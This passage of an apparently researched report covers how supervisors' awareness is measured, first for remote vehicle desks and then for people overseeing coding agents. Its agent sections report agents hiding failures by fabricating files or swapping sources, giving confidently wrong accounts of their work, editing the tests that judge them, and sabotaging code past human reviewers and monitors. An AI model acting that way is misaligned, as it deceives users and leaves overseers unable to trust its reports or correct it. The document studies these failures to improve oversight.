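The machine's "answer" comes from the state its software logged at the freeze. Before the trial, an engineer has to write down which logged value answers each question and how to convert it into an answer. For "What is blocking vehicle 7?", the answer might be the label of the nearest object in the vehicle's planned path. For "Where will vehicle 4 be in 30 seconds?", it is the vehicle's planned position at that time, and the engineer might accept any answer within 3 metres of the actual position. If someone chose these rules after seeing the results, they could make the machine look better informed than it was.

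When comparing the supervisor's awareness with the system's, the engineer should use the state that the planning software acted on. Any description the software gives of itself in words is a separate output and may not match that state. The clocks must also agree, or a supervisor whose video is half a second old could be marked down because of the delay. Some values change too fast for a single reading to capture. In the seconds before the crash in Tempe, the system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, so a log of one instant would have made the classification look settled. Recording the last two or three seconds would reveal the changes.

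Sometimes the log has no field for the answer to a question. The hypothetical software, for example, has no field for whether a car has a driver. Such a question counts as not correct, but it belongs in a separate column because better sensors will not help if the software cannot record the fact.

Researchers can also use the log to check a supervisor's answer about how vehicle 7's software has classified the cars. To check an answer about what is actually in the street, they need an independent survey or the simulator's own record of the scene. A supervisor who says the cars are parked, but that the software has classified them as a queue, knows that the classification differs from their own, which is enough to prompt a correction. A supervisor who answers "parked" to both questions will expect vehicle 7 to drive round the cars, and will wait for it to do so instead of intervening.

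### How well awareness predicts performance

Companies care about these scores mainly because they expect aware supervisors to do better work. Endsley's meta-analysis gave average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or close to it. They reexamined 38 of the papers in her meta-analysis and found 241 reported correlations, of which 124 were not significant. Including all 241 lowered the average to 0.29.

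Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.59³). Most papers would therefore get full marks even though most individual tests would not reach significance. She defended this by arguing that not every kind of awareness matters to every kind of performance. This is reasonable, but a researcher has to say which kinds matter before looking at the results.

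The recalculated figure is also flawed because Bakdash and colleagues kept ten papers that had treated repeated measurements of the same people as measurements of different people. A broader 2022 meta-analysis by Bakdash and others covered 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so people with better awareness may perform slightly worse in some tasks.

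*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the 2026 meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, gives the newest estimate of the association between situation awareness and performance. It describes the association as moderate, which by convention means a correlation of about 0.3. The meta-analysis combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, but only some of them concern performance. The rest link awareness to seven factors that might influence it, of which the type of task had the strongest association. It probably shares many studies with the earlier meta-analysis, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

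A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in awareness account for 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation in performance. If both follow bell curves, a supervisor in the top half for awareness has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 per cent for someone picked at random. The true correlation could be stronger, because unreliable tests weaken the observed one. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. If the consistency were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true correlation of 0.26/√0.5, or about 0.37.

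The link between awareness and performance is enough to justify measuring awareness as a clue to why people succeed or fail. It does not justify approving a display because awareness scores rose, or removing a supervisor because of a low score. It also does not show that raising awareness would raise performance by the same proportion. Experienced people may be both more aware and better at the job, and a shift that is going well is easier to follow.

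There is less evidence on shared awareness. The National Academies cite four studies in which it predicted how well teams performed, but list its role in human-AI teams as needing research.

### An acceptance test

Awareness predicts performance only modestly, so a company should test both before opening a remote desk. An acceptance test evaluates the supervisor, the display and the vehicles' software together, and its result determines whether the desk may open.

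A test of shared awareness has to include *seeded failures*, faults that the testers introduce on purpose, because ordinary operation reveals little. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, 99 people judged driving situations with or without explanations of the car's behaviour. In surprising events, explanations improved perception by 1.29 standard deviations, comprehension by 1.00 and projection by 0.61. In unsurprising events they made no significant difference. If 5 events in 100 had been surprising, the average gain in perception would have been roughly 0.15, small enough that a company might have dropped a useful feature.

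Some of the seeded failures should be sensor faults. To reproduce the vehicle 9 failure, testers have to introduce the position error before the data goes to both the planning software and the supervisor's map. If they changed only the software's copy, the map would still be correct, and the supervisor could catch an error that would be invisible in real use.

The number of failures the test needs depends on the claim the company wants to make. To be 95 per cent confident that supervisors miss fewer than 5 per cent of failures, the testers need to see them notice 59 in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the testers allow one miss, they need 93 failures. At the invented desk's rate of 5.76 hazards per eight-hour shift, that takes about 16 shifts. Packing the failures into two days would be cheaper, but the supervisors would come to expect them. The shifts also have to be full length,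 so that the result reflects the vigilance decrement, and the load should match the busiest hours the desk will face.

Freezing the task to ask people questions also makes them more alert, so the testers should measure awareness in separate sessions and leave the long shifts uninterrupted. The pass marks below are invented.

| Part of the test | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | Make the software take parked cars for a queue, and similar errors | At most 1 of 93 unnoticed after three minutes |
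| Needless interventions | Count orders to stop a vehicle that had no problem | At most 2 per shift |
| Rare event | Have eight of the twelve vehicles ask for help at once | No vehicle blocks an emergency route for more than a minute |
| Faulty sensor | Shift one vehicle's position slowly by 8 metres | A cross-check or the supervisor stops the vehicle before it enters the wrong lane |
| Full shift | Compare the last two hours with the first two | Median time to notice rises by no more than 20% |
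| Shared awareness | Freeze the task 20 times, with ten questions each | 80% correctly shared, and every shared wrong answer traced to its source |

Under the second row, a nervous supervisor can't pass by halting everything. The first row is demanding, and the students in the 1993 gauge experiments, who caught a third of failures when the system's reliability was constant, would have fallen far short of it. If the supervisors in this invented example also fail, the company learns that it can't count on them to catch these errors and has to prevent the errors or have software detect them.

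The company has to set the pass marks before the first shift. If it used five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a falsely good result, it would have a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one such result to advertise. Picking out good results in this way also inflated the correlations with performance. After a failed test, the testers also need new faults for the retest, because supervisors will have learned the old ones.

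### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components used in managing road traffic or the electricity supply, and software that selects job applicants. Most road vehicles fall under separate EU vehicle-approval rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account, so the invented fleet is only an illustration here.

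The duties were due to apply to the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and several papers still give that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

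| What overseers must be able to do | Can a company test it? |
|---|---|
| Stop the system safely | Yes. Press the button in many situations, and measure the time and where the vehicle ends up |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Mostly. Seed wrong advice and count how much of it people reject |
| Interpret its output correctly | Yes, with questions that have a right answer |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Yes for seeded anomalies, no for those nobody has thought of |
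| Understand its capacities and limitations | In part. Ask what the system will do in cases it handles badly |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Hardly. A test can measure over-reliance, but people can know about the tendency and still give in to it |

The article sets no numerical thresholds. It requires measures "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and abilities that are "appropriate and proportionate". No experiment can determine what is proportionate, although technical standards could later set numbers for particular uses. The article also concerns what a system *enables* people to do. A maker could provide a clear display and a working stop button, and its customer's supervisors could still miss half the failures by the seventh hour of a shift. A separate article requires organizations that use a system to assign its oversight to people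 with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company can test competence, but it will not learn from a trial whether an employee would dare to halt the whole fleet on a busy evening with a manager watching.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. An inspector can easily check for two signatures. But both people could make the same mistake if they compared the same blurred image with the same photograph, and the inspector couldn't detect this from the signatures.

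## Supervising software agents

A software agent is a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a company's accounts. Most agents now run on a language model, so people can give them goals in ordinary sentences. The person who sets the task usually also has to supervise the work. Much of the research is on agents that write code, because researchers can check code objectively by running it.

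### What the supervisor can see

Suppose the hypothetical delivery company asks a coding agent to fix the program that calculates customers' bills. The supervisor relies on four kinds of records, because there is no street camera to check.

| Record | What it registers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The commands the agent ran and the files it opened | Effects outside the systems that keep the log |
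| Tests (short programs that run the code on an example and check the answer) | Whether the code handles those examples | Any case that nobody wrote a test for |
| Diff (a list of the lines that changed) | Exactly what is different in the files | Lines that should have changed but didn't |
| The agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | Anything it leaves out or gets wrong |

These records are less independent than they look. If the agent treats a refund as only a note on the account, it may write code that ignores refunds, tests that expect refunds to be ignored, and a summary reporting that refunds work. The log will correctly record that every test passed. To expose this common-source error, the supervisor needs something the agent did not produce, such as an example worked out by hand.

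An agent's summary of its own work deserves the most suspicion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by substituting other sources or fabricating files. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and are given just as confidently as the correct ones.

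Supervisors can't read a coding agent's output as fast as the agent can write it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for coding agents, six to nine times the average adult's reading speed of about 5.3. At 40 tokens per second, an agent that wrote without pausing would produce 18,000 words in ten minutes, which would take its supervisor an hour and a quarter to read. A supervisor with three such agents would have three times as much to read.

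The display also cannot be based on physical laws. A leaking tank upsets a mass balance, but an agent that copies a customer list to an outside website leaves the original unchanged. Designers have to rely on rules that people made, for example that a customer's balance equals charges minus refunds, or that the agent may change only certain files. The agent may be able to change such a rule, because the tests that check it are files too. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* by Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had to make sure that an agent "doesn't make up criteria or change criteria as it goes". The obvious precaution is to keep the most important tests where the agent cannot edit them.

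Stopping a software agent is also less of a safeguard than stopping a physical machine. A delivery vehicle that stops stays where it is, but an agent that stops halfway through correcting customers' bills may leave half of them uncorrected, and stopping it does not undo any e-mails it has already sent.

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most direct test of how well people check an agent's work. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers had told them that these checks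 covered only basic functions.

Each participant received code from six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent), excluding one of the 72 cases that had no usable result. In one task, which closely resembled the invented company's, the program had to calculate a balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but one with a 40-dollar charge and a 40-dollar refund would have exposed the fault, because the code would return 40 instead of zero.

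The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed after running only the required checks | 6 |
| Missed after general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Missed after testing a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Missed although a test had exposed it | 5 |
| Recognized but not fixed | 4 |
| Fixed after checks aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
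| Fixed in another way | 2 |

Participants skipped extra checks altogether in only 6 of the 43 failures, so telling people to check more would not have helped much. Over half came from checks that were not aimed at anything in particular. Five people had the evidence in front of them but missed its meaning, which in Endsley's terms is perception without comprehension.

People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had resolved the defect (4.30 in the first round of three tasks) or not (4.12), so a company would learn very little by asking its supervisors how confident they were.

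Time was a better clue to whether participants would resolve a silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of the difference must be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. They went without typing for 62 per cent of the time on resolved defects, compared with 43 per cent on missed ones, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heartbeat and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect poor supervision with body sensors.

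Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success.

Performance improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognized more of the defects in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant had expected all three to be right, learned that one had failed, and checked more thoroughly from then on. The improvement is encouraging for training, but every participant got the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. Average confidence barely changed,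 from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from twelve people and the second from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The counts also seem to be one success short, since they total 13 and the paper's overall rate of 40 per cent for these cases implies 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate rises to 18 per cent.

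Fading alertness does not fully explain the result either. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had merely faded after the failure, the rate should have returned to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent. A correct result after a failure may have reassured people that the trouble was over, or these six people may have been worse at the task.

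The overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75 per cent of the billing defects but only 8 per cent of those in another task. Two thirds of the tasks contained faulty code, which probably made participants more suspicious than people whose agents are usually right, but one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Malicious code may be even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56 per cent accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them.

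### How developers supervise agents at work

In practice, developers rarely watch their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed commands the agent must never run, and worked out a plan with it. They did most of the rest afterwards, when they reviewed the result. They could leave their agents unwatched partly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly.

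Park and colleagues watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers compared the results with the five stages that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had described for supervisors of autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning and teaching had largely merged, because an agent can follow a plan written in ordinary language. Developers also drew a separate stage for waiting, during which they started another agent, did other work or watched YouTube. Some of what was learned was stored in files of advice that the agent reads at the start of the next task, rather than in the supervisor's memory.

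Developers also seem to write more about reviewing than about monitoring. Park and colleagues collected 1,114 passages about supervision from 30 Reddit discussions. About a third of them (366) concerned reviewing finished work, and only 73 concerned monitoring an agent while it ran. These counts do not measure how developers spend their time, but they are consistent with what the interviewed developers said.

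A supervisor who chooses to wait while the agent works is out of the loop and has to rebuild a situation model from the records when it finishes. This is manageable after a five-minute task, but some developers on Reddit reported that their agents could run for days with a good enough plan. Incident reports that AI developers published in 2026 describe agent activity that supervisors learned about only afterwards.

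Reviewing takes effort too. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's code is harder to read than their own, and that after each correction they have to review it all again in case something else has changed. They had developed four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the summary for anything odd.
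- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can review. That is fair, but the second shortcut fails to catch silent defects, and the fourth means that supervisors check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

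Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when their answers matched. Matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness if the agents share a source of error, such as ambiguous instructions or similar training data.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published a study in 2026 of how people use it. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

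People may be learning where to direct their attention. They stop approving harmless steps one by one and intervene when something goes wrong. They may lose little by doing so, because constant permission requests lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

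The rise in interruptions could come from the change in settings alone, so it is not clear evidence against complacency. Suppose 12 turns in 100 contain a mistake. A new user who sees every permission request refuses permission in four of those 12 turns and interrupts in five others. An experienced user who has turned the requests off can only interrupt, and does so in nine. The interruption rate has risen from 5 to 9 per cent, but both users have caught nine mistakes and missed three.

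Neither of Anthropic's figures includes mistakes that nobody noticed. People who keep using an agent may also differ from those who give up on it, so comparing new and experienced users does not show how individuals change. The experiment with silent defects did count misses and found no advantage for people with more experience of agents. Both readings may therefore be partly right. Experienced users could be quicker to notice an agent that has stalled or set off in the wrong direction, but no better at noticing code that is wrong but passes its tests. A company could test this by planting silent errors in ordinary work and comparing how many its new and experienced staff catch.

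### A dashboard for several agents

Many developers now run several coding agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 of them, most of whom ran two to four agents. The developers sometimes forgot what they had told an agent, or discovered that one had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out model includes this kind of delay as waiting caused by lost awareness.

The researchers built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside existing agents. The developer pastes in a list of tickets, which are written requests for changes to a program. A language model identifies tickets that would edit the same file or depend on one another, and proposes which tickets agents can work on at the same time. While the agents work, the tool saves their full records and produces a longer summary and a very short one of each. A dashboard shows a card for every ticket. The card is blue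 while the agent is running, yellow when it needs the developer and green when it reports that it has finished.

Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for six similar tickets without it. Half used the tool first.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
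| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress* | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on* | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent* | 3.94 | 4.13 |

(An asterisk marks participants' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.)

Participants completed tickets 63 per cent faster and supervised about one more agent at a time, but these two differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in participants' knowledge of what each agent was working on narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

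The gain in speed is weak evidence of the quality of the work, because participants did not have to review any code and the researchers confirmed only that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the program. A ticket with a silent defect would have counted as complete. When asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. The awareness scores are self-ratings, so they have the same weakness as SART.

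The tool may even have taken away some of what people need to judge an agent's work. Developers without it had to piece together what each agent had done whenever they switched between agents, which was tiring but kept their knowledge fresh. One participant who used the tool described "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to thinking less hard. Long and colleagues conclude that a dashboard should give developers a quick way to get from the summary back to the code. This is sensible, particularly because a language model writes the summaries and could leave out important details.

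ParallelPilot looks useful for keeping several agents busy but unproven as a way to catch their mistakes. The evidence comes from one short experiment that the tool's designers ran with their coworkers.

### Whether there is a loop to be in

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Bainbridge made the same argument about automated plants, and here it applies to users who no longer do the work and only approve a stream of requests.

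Developers often train language models on people's reactions to their output, a step that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. If an approval counts as a sign of success, a tired supervisor's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confident, easily skimmed output, which would make the next supervisor's job harder.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking sustained use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and they present the training loop as a possibility. To show that supervising agents weakens these abilities, researchers would need to follow supervisors over months or years. The experiment with silent defects lasted only one session, and participants got better at finding defects during it. The interviews with developers support the argument, but Samir Passi co-wrote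 both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. They propose many remedies, including breaks, regular practice without the agent, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. One of the simpler remedies is to ask supervisors at important moments which assumption their approval depends on. This would address the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment, where people checked without deciding what might be wrong. It would also delay every decision where it is used, and it needs testing.

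Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a control loop, the effect of each action feeds back to the sensors. A system that helps to decide how urgently a patient needs care takes in information from many sources and produces a decision, but the outcome does not routinely flow back to those sources, so there is no loop for a person to be in. They argue that the phrase lets sellers suggest safety without explaining what the person does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

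A survey of over a hundred studies suggests that adding a person may not help. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance most on decision tasks and improved it on creative tasks. In the silent-defect experiment, however, people clearly helped, because all 71 defects would have remained without them.

The objection concerns decision systems and only partly applies to software agents. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the result and changes the code is working in a real feedback loop, and a supervisor can be part of it. But if a company's agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, the customer may give up without writing back, and neither the agent nor its supervisor will see any evidence of the error. A designer could check which of the agent's possible actions return evidence of their effects, and require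 a person to approve the others in advance.
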